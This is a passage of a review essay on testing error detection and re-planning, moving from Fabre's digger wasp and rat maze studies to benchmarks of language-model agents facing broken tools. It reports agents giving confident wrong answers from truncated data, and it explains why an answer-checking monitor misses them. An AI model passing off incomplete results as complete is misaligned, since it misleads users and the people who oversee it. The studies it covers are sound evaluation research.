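### The wasp and the moved cricket

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets for its young to eat. It leaves each cricket at the entrance, goes inside alone, then comes out and drags the cricket in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved a cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. The wasp came out, fetched the cricket back to the entrance and went in alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same wasp, and each time it went in alone again instead of dragging the cricket straight in.

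The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it. Hofstadter called such behaviour "sphexish". Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story through its sources and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start.

Fabre also reported on a second colony, some distance from the first. After he had moved the cricket two or three times, a wasp there dragged it straight into the burrow, and its neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, in another place, he found wasps as persistent as those in the first colony. Fabre treated the flexible wasps as a minority, and the popular story left them out. Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, and Hofstadter took it from Wooldridge's 1968 book, which has almost the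 same passage. Keijzer found that a work cited in the 1963 book describes, in a single paragraph, both Fabre's result and a wasp that did change its behaviour.

George and Elizabeth Peckham had tested that wasp, an American *Sphex*, on three days. It stopped making the extra visit after about four moves on each of the first two days and after seven on the third. In later work on a related genus, one species repeated the visit up to twenty times before changing its behavior, while another stopped after three or four.

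Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test of 31 wasps in 1985. While a wasp was in its burrow, she moved its prey to one of 15 positions up to eight centimetres from the entrance, using all 15 in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. After the full series, Brockmann left the prey where the wasp had put it, and the wasp always dragged it in. This control shows that the wasps repeated the visit because she had moved the prey.

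The visit may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought prey could easily get stuck if a wasp pulled it in backwards. A wasp that repeats the visit after finding its prey out of place may have a good reason to reposition it.

Even Fabre's most persistent wasp noticed that the cricket had moved, because it looked around, found the cricket and brought it back. The forty repetitions are therefore poor evidence that the wasp failed to detect errors. At most, they show that it did not change its routine when the same error recurred.

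### Four faults in an agent's tools

A language-model agent depends on its tools for nearly everything it observes, so breaking a tool is an easy way to give it something to detect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan placed a layer of software between the agents and their tools that could make a single call go wrong. The 24 tasks had several steps and took place in small simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account and a car's controls. Each agent did every task without a fault and with each of these four:

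- **Timeout:** the call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the tool disappears, and a call to it returns a message that it is unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejects the call because it doesn't recognise the name of an input.
- **Corrupted value:** the call succeeds but the agent receives a wrong result of the right type, such as a number that is 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing.

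The corrupted value was the only silent fault. It changed only what the agent saw, so the environment ended up as it would have after a normal call.

Kraishan tested three pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The first model in each pair reasons at length before it acts. None of the six was among the strongest models available when the study appeared in October 2026, so the results are not estimates of how the best current agents would perform.

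In 226 of the 1,920 trials, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent never called the affected tool, and Kraishan excluded these trials. For the rest, a separate language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge saw one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, but was not told whether there had been a fault.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a clean run | Extra steps compared with clean runs |
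|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three loud faults. The rates for these faults are almost identical even though the faults call for different responses, which suggests that the agents were mainly reacting to the error message. Timing does not explain the lower rate for corrupted values, because timeouts and corrupted values both typically occurred at the second step.

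However, the 58.8% has to be judged against a maximum below 100%, because an agent cannot detect every corrupted value. It can tell that a fuel reading is wrong if the reading exceeds the size of the tank, or that a list has lost an item if it saw the full list just before. But it may have no way to tell that a share price is 20% too high if it has never seen the price before. To measure how well agents use the evidence they have, an experimenter would need to separate the corrupted values that contradicted something the agent knew from those that did not.

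### Why false alarms matter

An agent that complained about every result would detect every fault. Its detection rate would be 100%, and its complaints would carry no information.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that an agent really detects a proportion *d* of the faults, and that after the others it reports a problem as often as it does when nothing is wrong. If *f* is that false-alarm rate (26.8% in this study), the observed rate *H* is

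*H* = *d* + (1 − *d*) · *f*, so *d* = (*H* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

For corrupted values, *d* = (0.588 − 0.268)/0.732, or about 0.44. For the loud faults it is about 0.88. On this model, the agents detected fewer than half of the silent faults, even though they reported a problem after 58.8% of them. If the false-alarm rate had also been 58.8%, those reports would have been no evidence of detection.

The baseline also has to exclude real errors. These environments sometimes produce them, as when a login fails, and agents acknowledged 90% of them in the clean trials. Acknowledging a real error is correct, so Kraishan calculated the false-alarm rate only from calls that had succeeded.

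The baseline is still imperfect because the judge looked at the middle of the run in clean trials, whereas many faults occurred in the first two steps. An agent halfway through a task has had more time to run into difficulties and may still be talking about them. If so, the actual false-alarm rate at the start of a run would be lower than 26.8%, and the agents would have detected more of the silent faults than the model estimates.

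### Noticing, changing course and recovering

The study counted a run as a recovery if every recorded field of the environment's final state matched that of a clean run by the same model on the same task. The Claude model without extended thinking matched its own clean runs in 84.4% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the thinking version of Qwen3 each did so in 41.7%.

Against the overall 63.3% agreement between clean runs, only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Agents could retry a call that had timed out, but no retry would bring back a missing tool. (The trials also stopped after 15 tool calls, a limit that 27% of them reached, so some agents might have recovered with more time.)

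Agents nearly always noticed that a tool was missing, but usually didn't reach the clean result. They missed many corrupted values, yet reached the clean result about as often as they did without a fault. In ToolMaze, a benchmark whose tasks offer alternative routes, silent faults instead lowered recovery the most. Corrupted values looked harmless in Kraishan's test partly because of how it measured recovery. If an agent reads a false fuel level and passes it on to the user, the state of the car is unaffected, so the run can count as a recovery even though the user now has the wrong information.

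Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the problem and 55.7% of trials where they did not. This comparison combines a silent fault, which was hard to notice and had little effect on the final state, with a missing tool, which was easy to notice and hard to overcome. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had noticed. When the analysis also adjusted for the model used, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.098). Some of the apparent benefit of noticing therefore came from differences between models.

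In the reasoning models, noticing a problem and changing course seemed to be separate. On the same task and fault, they were 9.3 percentage points less likely than their non-reasoning siblings to treat the result as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within chance. Most of the contrast came from Qwen3, whose reasoning model noticed the problem 16.6 points less often and changed its action 17.8 points more often.

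The study counted any next action that differed from the affected call as a change of plan, even if only one input was different. An agent could meet this standard without choosing a new course, either by correcting a parameter name or by overlooking a corrupted value and moving on to the next step of its original plan. The reasoning models may have changed course more, or they may have ignored more problems and carried on. A breakdown of the changed actions by fault type would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent can't carry on as if the call had worked when the tool is missing.

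### Asking the agent to check

Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models asking them to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This did not reliably improve detection in either model. The detection rate rose by 0.6 points in the standard model and 2.5 points in the thinking model, and for corrupted values it went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Recovery and false alarms did not change either.

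In an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, a short warning did help models detect silent errors, but those models were asked to judge a single tool output. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when an agent has to notice a problem in the middle of a longer task. The agents may also have checked but had nothing to check against. Telling an agent to compare a result with its expectations doesn't help if it has none, though a more specific instruction, such as "compare the balance with the last one you saw", might help where the evidence exists. Only one prompt was tested, on two closely related models, so other prompts may work better.

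### How partial data becomes a confident wrong answer

Checking only the final state of an environment can miss a false report, so it also makes sense to grade what the agent tells the user. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded these reports in 2,100 runs with planned faults. The agents worked on 30 tasks with known answers, using real files, databases and a local web server. The nine types of fault included denied permission, a locked database and a truncated result. Some could clear on a retry, while others returned every time.

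The researchers sorted the final answers into three groups. Correct answers could come from any valid workaround, and fabricated answers asserted a wrong or unsupported value. Honest failures either reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, though "honest" is a generous label for giving no result.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
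| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

The two Llama models date from 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the strongest agents of late 2026 fabricate answers. The comparison between Haiku and DeepSeek is more informative, because they gave correct answers almost equally often but Haiku fabricated more than three times as many answers as DeepSeek.

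In one run, the task was to find the total revenue in a table, but the tool returned only half of the rows, without an error message. The agent added up those rows correctly and reported $32,000 as the total for all rows. The true total was $48,750. The agent wrongly assumed that it had seen the whole table. "Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the agent did not invent the number.

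Truncated results led to fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% for denied permission and 13.2% for a failed login. The rate was probably higher when data was actually lost, because the truncation changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault (for example, the result might have had only one row).

Different faults affect different tools and steps, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison in which the same call went wrong in the same place and only what it returned changed. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after the message that data was unavailable. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, still fabricated in 33%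 of runs after that message, compared with 37% with partial data.

The researchers call the underlying mechanism silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives and builds its answer on it. They contrast this with an agent repeatedly retrying a broken tool and eventually making something up. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once.

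These two figures don't show that retrying makes agents honest, because runs with truncated results, which have a high rate of fabrication, all fall into the group with few retries. A truncated result doesn't visibly fail, so the researchers separately counted how often agents repeated the affected call after receiving partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs, agents repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. Repeating the call would often have returned damaged data again, so the agent needed a different check, such as counting the rows in the file with another tool.

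The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the choice of model explained about 4%, so most of the variation came from other sources. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. That holds for the nine faults and four models tested, but a study with more varied models could reverse the order.

### Checking an answer against the data

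An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults. It worked well when the agent had received an error message, cutting the rate after denied permission from 15% to 6%, but the rate with truncated results rose from 38% to 40%. The agents could follow an instruction about missing data only when they had detected that data was missing. This fits Kraishan's failure to improve detection with a prompt.

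Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. It used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to look for problems after an error had appeared, and ordinary code to check the final answer. The code searched the tool outputs for the answer's main values and flagged the answer if it found none of them. If the answer was a total, an average or a count, the code recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved. Sonnet then checked whether the remaining answers addressed the right question. If the monitor flagged a problem, the agent could revise its answer once.

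With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. On truncated results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code checks alone it was 40.7%. The revenue example shows why, since adding up the retrieved rows again gives $32,000 and the answer passes. The monitor and the agent would be checking the answer against the same incomplete data, so neither would find a difference. To detect the missing rows, they would need independent information, such as the number of rows the table should contain.

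### Noticing without saying so

Kraishan's measure of detection depends on what the agent wrote, so if an agent noticed a strange value and said nothing, the judge recorded that it had not noticed. The judge could also misread what the agent did say, so Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand to check. Kraishan and the judge agreed about whether the agent had treated the result as a problem in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded.

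Some of that agreement would arise by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.69, which implies that two coders guessing at the same overall rates would have agreed about 55% of the time. An earlier scheme also tried to identify agents that had noticed something odd and explained it away. Its kappa was only 0.47, and Kraishan dropped it. The text was a usable guide to whether an agent had acknowledged a problem but a poor one to what it had made of it.

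Silent noticing could also explain part of the result for reasoning models, which do much of their work in a separate stage before they reply. If a model spots a wrong value at that stage and calls another tool without mentioning the error, the judge may find no sign of detection in its reply. The run would then show less noticing and more changes of action. Kraishan found this pattern, but models that ignored the problem and moved on would also have produced it.

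*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gives some reason to doubt that reasoning makes agents less alert. When Kaynar and colleagues made their agents act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on truncated results. The proportion of correct answers hardly changed. Kraishan, however, compared separately trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked. Still, if written reasoning helps an agent catch incomplete data, a low rate of explicit complaints is weak evidence that a reasoning model has missed the problem.

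Grading the final answer avoids having to interpret an agent's remarks. On a sample of 216 runs, two language-model judges agreed on 94% of the grades when they compared answers with the truth, but on only 67% when they sorted the agents' behaviour into detailed categories. The final answer still doesn't show whether the agent detected the error, because an agent may suspect that rows are missing and report the total anyway, or it may notice nothing and get the right answer because the missing rows didn't matter. Silent ingestion is inferred from the wrong answers and the lack of repeated calls.

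A better behavioural sign of error detection would be a check that the agent makes more often after a false result than after a true one. Suppose a car's fuel gauge reads 5 litres when the tank holds 40. If the agent reads the gauge again or looks up when it last filled the tank, and rarely does so after a correct reading of 5 litres, it has probably noticed that something is wrong, even if it doesn't say so. Refuelling would not be evidence of this, because an agent that believed the gauge might also refuel.

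## Telling re-planning from retrying and habit

After an agent notices a problem, it still has to decide what to do. If an airline permanently rejects the flight agent's booking to Rome, the agent has to re-plan, perhaps by booking with another airline or by flying to Naples and taking a train from there.

Several other responses can look like re-planning. The agent might retry by submitting the same booking again. It might change the seat or the payment card with no reason to think that either caused the rejection. Or it might follow a stored rule for this failure, such as "if a booking fails, take the next flight on the list", regardless of that flight's destination. Any of these could end with a seat to Rome, so the result alone doesn't show whether the agent re-planned.

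Retrying is easy to see in a log and is often the right thing to do. If the booking system had only timed out, an agent that rearranged the whole journey would have re-planned unnecessarily. A test of re-planning must therefore ensure that the old plan no longer works.

Blind variation is harder to rule out. The experimenter can offer four alternatives, only one of which reaches Rome, and see which one the agent tries first. An agent that varies its actions blindly will try the right one first about a quarter of the time.

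An experimenter can detect a stored rule by keeping the failure the same and changing which alternative works. Suppose a thermostat switches on an electric heater whenever the boiler fails. Unplugging the heater would show that the thermostat is less resourceful than it looks, because it would keep switching the heater on to no effect. Similarly, the flight agent could get the same rejection in two versions of the task, with the next flight on the list going to Rome in one and Milan in the other.

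### The same place or the same turn

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1940s. Clark Hull thought that a rat in a maze learned habits, such as turning when it saw a particular junction. Edward Tolman thought that the rat learned the layout and expected food at a particular place. Both accounts predict that a trained rat will run straight to the food. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the maze that experimenters used to tell the two accounts apart.

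The maze has four arms in the shape of a plus sign. In training, the rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm, so it turns right at the centre. The experimenter then starts it in the south arm. If the rat turns right again, it ends up in the east arm, away from the food. To reach the west arm, it has to turn left, which it has never done in this maze.

The result depends on training and surroundings. Most rats go to the same place after a little practice but make the same turn after a lot. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes an experiment in which untreated rats shifted from going to the same place in a probe on day 8 to making the same turn in a probe on day 16. Goodman reports that rats tend to go to the same place in a room full of visible landmarks and to repeat the turn in a bare one, and that stress also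 favours the turn. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded that it would be fruitless to run more experiments to prove that rats were by nature place learners or turn learners.

A left turn from the south arm is good evidence against a fixed turning habit, but weaker evidence of a plan. In an early version of the test, the only landmark was a reflective disc, and the experimenters moved the disc instead of the rat. A rat that had learned to run towards the disc would have counted as a place learner, though running towards a disc can also be a habit. Later experimenters therefore surrounded the maze with several objects. They also have to rely on the first probe, because the rat may have learned from its outcome before the second.

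Repeating the same turn doesn't prove habit either, since the rat might still care about the food. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* reports that devaluing the food affects the two strategies to different degrees. It also discusses an apparently contrary result, in which devaluation changed the choices of overtrained mice that started from the opposite arm. Those mice had found the devalued food in the maze several times, so they may just have learned to avoid the turn that led to it.

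### Two doors and two rooms

The plus maze changes where the rat starts. A revaluation test changes a fact further along the route, then checks whether the system works out what the change means for a choice it has not practised since.

A hypothetical robot at the entrance to a building chooses between two corridors. The left corridor leads to door A, which opens into room X, where the robot earns 10 points. The right corridor leads to door B, which opens into room Y, where it earns 5 points. After enough runs, the robot always goes left.

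The experimenter makes room X worthless. She carries the robot straight to X, lets it find nothing there, and returns it to the entrance. In a separate test, she starts again from the original arrangement and swaps where the doors lead. She puts the robot down at each door and lets it go through, so it learns that A now opens into Y and B into X. In both tests the robot should then go right, because the right corridor is worth 5 against 0 in the first test and 10 against 5 in the second.

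The robot's choice depends on what it has stored. A robot with the simplest design stores only a value for each corridor, 10 for left and 5 for right, and revises a value only after walking down that corridor. It has not walked down either corridor since the change, so it goes left in both tests. Researchers call this model-free learning.

A second design stores a prediction of which rooms follow each corridor, and separately stores what each room is worth. It calculates

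*V*(corridor) = Σ *M*(corridor, room) · *R*(room),

where *M* is how often it expects to visit the room after entering the corridor, *R* is the room's worth, and the sum runs over both rooms. When X becomes worthless, the left corridor scores 1 · 0 + 0 · 5 = 0 and the right scores 0 · 0 + 1 · 5 = 5, so the robot goes right. When the doors swap, its stored predictions still have the left corridor ending in X. It gives the left corridor a value of 10 and goes the wrong way. These predictions are called a successor representation. In the general form set out in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, *M* covers every state the system might pass through and gives less weight to later visits.

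A robot that plans with a model stores each step separately, such as "left leads to door A" and "door A opens into Y", and combines them when it has to choose. After the swap, it works out that left now ends in Y and right ends in X, so it goes right.

| What the robot stores | Room X made worthless | Doors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each corridor | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Which rooms follow each corridor | Right | Left (wrong) |
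| Each step of the route | Right | Right |

As with rats tested in extinction, the experimenter must not let the robot practise the full route before the test, because even the simplest robot would learn to go right after a few unsuccessful trips down the left corridor.

Making X worthless is a form of outcome devaluation, so an animal that passes a devaluation test may be using stored predictions without planning at the moment of choice. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally treated success in either test as a sign of planning with a model. The door test is stricter, but a robot with stored predictions could still pass it by replaying its memories while it waited and correcting the predictions.

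### How people handle the two changes

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) gave people both tests. In the first of two experiments, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two three-image sequences that each ended in a reward, and said which starting image they preferred. Then they watched the sequences again from the second image onwards. In some games, the two rewards had changed places. In others, the links from the second image to the third had changed places, and in control games nothing had changed. Finally, they rated their preference between the starting images again, without having seen those images in the second viewing.

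The score measured how far people's preference shifted towards the starting image that was now better. People who relied only on stored values would not have shifted, and people who relied only on stored predictions would have shifted only when the rewards changed. People who planned every time would have shifted equally in both cases.

None of these fits the results. People shifted far more after both changes than in the control games (*p* < 0.001 for each), but they shifted more when the rewards had changed than when the links had (*p* < 0.01). Judging from the test statistics, the average shift beyond the control games was about 1.3 standard deviations of the individual differences for rewards and 1.2 for links, while the gap between the two conditions was only about 0.4. People therefore still made most of the adjustment when the links had changed, which was the harder test. Momennejad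 and colleagues explain the pattern as a mixture of stored predictions and planning. People also took longer to answer after the links had changed, which fits the idea that they were working something out.

A rival explanation is that links are simply harder to learn than rewards, so a planner with a half-learned map would show the same gap. In the first experiment, however, people reached the learning criterion no sooner when the rewards had changed than when the links had. The second experiment added a change that involved only rewards but altered the best route. Suppose door B also leads to a cupboard worth 1 point, which the robot has learned to ignore in favour of room Y. If the cupboard becomes worth 20, the robot's stored predictions still have the right corridor ending in Y, so it wrongly goes left even though no door has moved. Momennejad and colleagues report the predicted asymmetry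 in this experiment too.

Other researchers are less sure that people store such predictions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of a planner that learns about rewards faster than about links, which could also explain this kind of data. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* reports that mixtures of stored values and planning explained people's choices in a maze task better than successor models did. Whichever account is right, people's success after a reward changes is likely to overstate how well they will adapt when the route changes.

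### Faults that a retry can fix

Researchers usually force language-model agents to re-plan by breaking a tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* counted any different next action as a change of plan. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, set a stricter test. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. An agent does each task without a fault and with each of four faults, which are either loud or silent and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call to a tool, so a second call works, while a permanent fault affects every call.

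A retry is enough after a temporary fault, but the right response to a permanent one depends on the task. A hundred of the tasks have a single chain of steps with no alternatives, so the agent should stop and report the failure. In another hundred, the agent can replace the broken tool with an equivalent. In a third hundred, it has to switch to a different series of tools that reaches the same result. The rest are longer tasks that combine several choices of this kind. When a task has alternatives, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck, and at least one other route still works.

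A fault requires a new plan only if it is permanent and the task has alternatives. Even then, substituting an equivalent tool is close to varying a single step, so switching to a different series of steps is the clearest case of re-planning. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the nine models responded correctly to loud faults when the prompt had warned them that tools might fail.

| Model | Temporary fault: retry | Permanent, no alternative: stop | Permanent: use an equivalent | Permanent: switch to a different series |
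|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.0 | 44.8 | 72.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 25.8 | 61.1 | 35.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 82.8 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.3 | 28.4 | 63.9 | 21.4 |

Retrying and switching to a different series were tested on the same hundred tasks, so harder tasks don't explain the gap between the two results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 79% of those tasks when nothing went wrong. It dealt with nearly every temporary fault, but switched to a different series only about a third of the time when it needed to. Stronger models have come out since this study appeared in June 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

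The error messages complicate the comparison. Temporary faults came with messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and permanent ones with messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed". An agent could therefore follow a stored rule for each message without testing whether a retry would work. If both faults produced the same uninformative message, the agent would have to retry and draw its own conclusion from the result.

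GPT-5.5 seems to have followed such a rule. With the warning in its prompt, it correctly stopped after 85.7% of permanent loud faults when there was no alternative, but it succeeded after only 5.2% when a different series of tools would have finished the job. Without the warning, the figures were about 19% and 11.1%. The warning said that other combinations of tools might work, but also told agents to stop if no available approach could complete a step. GPT-5.5 may have learned from it to stop whenever a tool failed permanently. Zhu and colleagues count a justified stop as recovery, so an average over all the tasks would partly hide GPT-5.5's failures on tasks that had an alternative.

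### Wasted calls and missed routes

ToolMaze also has a measure aimed at trial and error. For a completed task,

recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed / calls made),

counting from the first faulty result. An agent that takes 12 calls where 6 would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed task has a cost of 1.

Failed tasks can account for nearly all of the high average costs that Zhu and colleagues read as a sign of agents getting stuck in futile trial and error. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to switch to a different series after a permanent loud fault, its average cost was 0.67. It completed 35 of the 100 tasks, and each failure counts as 1, so the 65 failures alone contribute 0.65. The remaining 0.02 or so means that roughly 6% of calls were wasted in each completed task, so when the model found the other route, it took it almost directly. Because all failures count the same, the measure can't show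 whether the model kept looping or gave up early in the failed runs.

Those direct recoveries are weak evidence against blind variation, because each task in this group has only two valid routes and an agent that has lost one has only one left. The longest tasks have six valid routes on average, which makes it easier to distinguish a search from a guess.

Silent faults test error detection and re-planning together. With the warning, agents across all nine models recovered from 81.4% of temporary loud faults but only 27.7% of temporary silent ones, although a second call would have fixed either. For permanent faults, the rates were 38.1% and 17.6%. An agent that accepts a negative price as genuine has no reason to re-plan, so loud faults better isolate re-planning.

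Success on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to whether a system detects errors and re-plans. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success on tasks without faults, but only 5 points in recovery from faults. Six models from four developers are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

### Plans that keep meeting new constraints

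In ToolMaze the alternative routes exist from the start, whereas *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) leaves the range of possible plans open and gradually rules parts of it out. *AdaPlanBench* gave ten models 307 household problems, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each problem has hidden constraints. At the middle level of difficulty, an average of about 20 concern the world, such as having no iron at home, and 22 come from the user, such as a worry about tools that produce high heat.

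The model writes a plan. If the plan breaks any constraints, a simulated user reveals those constraints and the model writes a new plan. The exchange ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when the model runs out of turns, or when two plans in a row break only constraints the user has already revealed.

A retry cannot succeed here, because the same plan would break the same constraint. Changing one detail may not help either. Replacing the iron with a hair straightener solves the problem of the missing iron but not the worry about heat. Dampening the suit and hanging it up would require neither an iron nor heat.

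Language-model judges checked each plan against the constraints and scored it from 1 to 5 on whether the tools would be available, whether they would have the intended physical effect, whether the plan would accomplish the task and whether it was safe. The accuracy figure counts only final plans that broke no constraints and averaged at least 4 on every scale.

| Model | Ended with a plan that broke no constraints | Accuracy | Known constraints broken again, per problem |
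|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% | 0.86 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a permitted plan most often, but fewer than four in ten of those plans were good enough to count, compared with about three in four of GPT-5's. A model can thus change course whenever it meets an obstacle and still not reach the goal. Re-planning in the full sense requires both changing course and choosing a new course that leads to the goal.

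Forgetting explains only part of the models' failures. When Liu and colleagues listed all the constraints revealed so far in every turn, four models typically produced permitted plans 5 to 15 percentage points more often, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points in three of the four. In another experiment, they told models which quality scales a plan had failed and let them revise it. Accuracy rose by around 10 points, but the share of permitted plans fell by roughly 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. The models fixed the fault they had just been told about but broke constraints they had previously met.

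Constraints from the user caused more failures than constraints on the world. Liu and colleagues suggest that one preference can rule out many tools. "No iron" excludes a single object, and a model can satisfy it by naming another. "No high heat" excludes irons, steamers and hair dryers, so the model has to work out what they have in common. This makes user constraints a better test for blind variation. User constraints may also be harder because they exclude more tools, which an experimenter could check by comparing user and world constraints that rule out the same number.

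The more accurate models also uncovered more constraints per turn, with correlations of about 0.9 across the ten models. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models explored more varied plans. But longer plans that mention more tools would also run into more constraints, and might score better because they are more thorough.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from revising a plan. Average quality fell over successive turns, but problems that a model solves quickly drop out, so the later turns contain the harder ones. An experimenter could give a fresh copy of the model all the constraints that the original had uncovered by the end of an exchange. If the fresh copy wrote a much better plan, the original's difficulty would have been in revising its earlier plans. If its plan were just as weak, the model would have trouble planning under those constraints even without having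 to revise a plan.

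## Intervening on internal state

Even a system that plans well may not act on its plans. The fine-tuned model that put the phone in the drawer had just written, correctly, that both phones belonged in the safe. To learn whether a plan or goal inside a system drives its actions, an experimenter has to change that plan or goal and see whether the actions change to match.

An agent's written plan, or a pattern of activity inside a neural network, could predict what the system does without causing it, so being able to read the plan is not enough to show that it controls behavior. Similarly, if a thermostat has a lamp that lights up whenever it signals for heat, someone watching the lamp can predict when the radiators will warm up, but unscrewing the bulb has no effect on the heating.

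### Probes and patches

The internal state of a neural network consists of activations, the numbers its units compute as it processes an input. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read information from those activations. They run the network many times, record the activations, and label each record with the fact they are looking for, such as which way the agent turned next. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights *w*<sub>*k*</sub> for each possible answer *k*. It multiplies each activation in the list *h* by the matching weight and adds up the results:

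score of *k* = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · *h*.

The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. If the activations still hold a copy of the input, a powerful enough probe could also compute the information itself from that copy. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input and seeing how much worse it does.

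Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another run. For example, researchers might run a network once with the goal on its left and once with the goal on its right, then copy some activations from the second run into the first. If the network heads right even though its input still shows the goal on the left, those activations influence where it goes. Researchers can also add a chosen list of numbers to the activations.

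For a causal test of internal state, the experimenter holds the input *x* fixed, changes the state to *s*′, and predicts the action *a*′ that the new state calls for. She also makes a sham change of equal size, *s*″. The result is

effect = Pr(*a*′ | *x*, *s*′) − Pr(*a*′ | *x*, *s*″).

The sham change has to be as large as the real one because a large enough disturbance can change behaviour just by doing damage. Hitting a thermostat with a hammer also affects the heating. The prediction has to be specific for the same reason, since a damaged system will probably do something different but is less likely to do the one thing predicted. (Unlike Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent, this test leaves the effects of actions alone.)

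### Editing what an agent has written down

Many language-model agents keep their memories and plans as text, which is easy to edit. Suppose the flight agent can't get a flight to Rome and saves a plan to fly to Naples and take a train. The experimenter pauses it, changes "Naples" to "Pisa" in the plan, and lets it continue with the same search results. If it books a flight to Pisa, the saved plan affects which flight it books. As a control, the experimenter could change a detail that should not affect the flight, such as a restaurant's name.

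Jia made many changes to text of this general kind. The six permitted actions were to choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the case as invalid. Option A was the right choice at first, and Jia then made one of these changes:

- **Reason:** the decisive reason now favours B, so the model should choose B.
- **Memory:** an earlier commitment conflicts with the model's first impulse, so it should recall the commitment.
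- **Veto:** a constraint rules out the first choice, so it should veto.
- **Self-continuity:** a long-term commitment supports the first choice, so it should stay with A.

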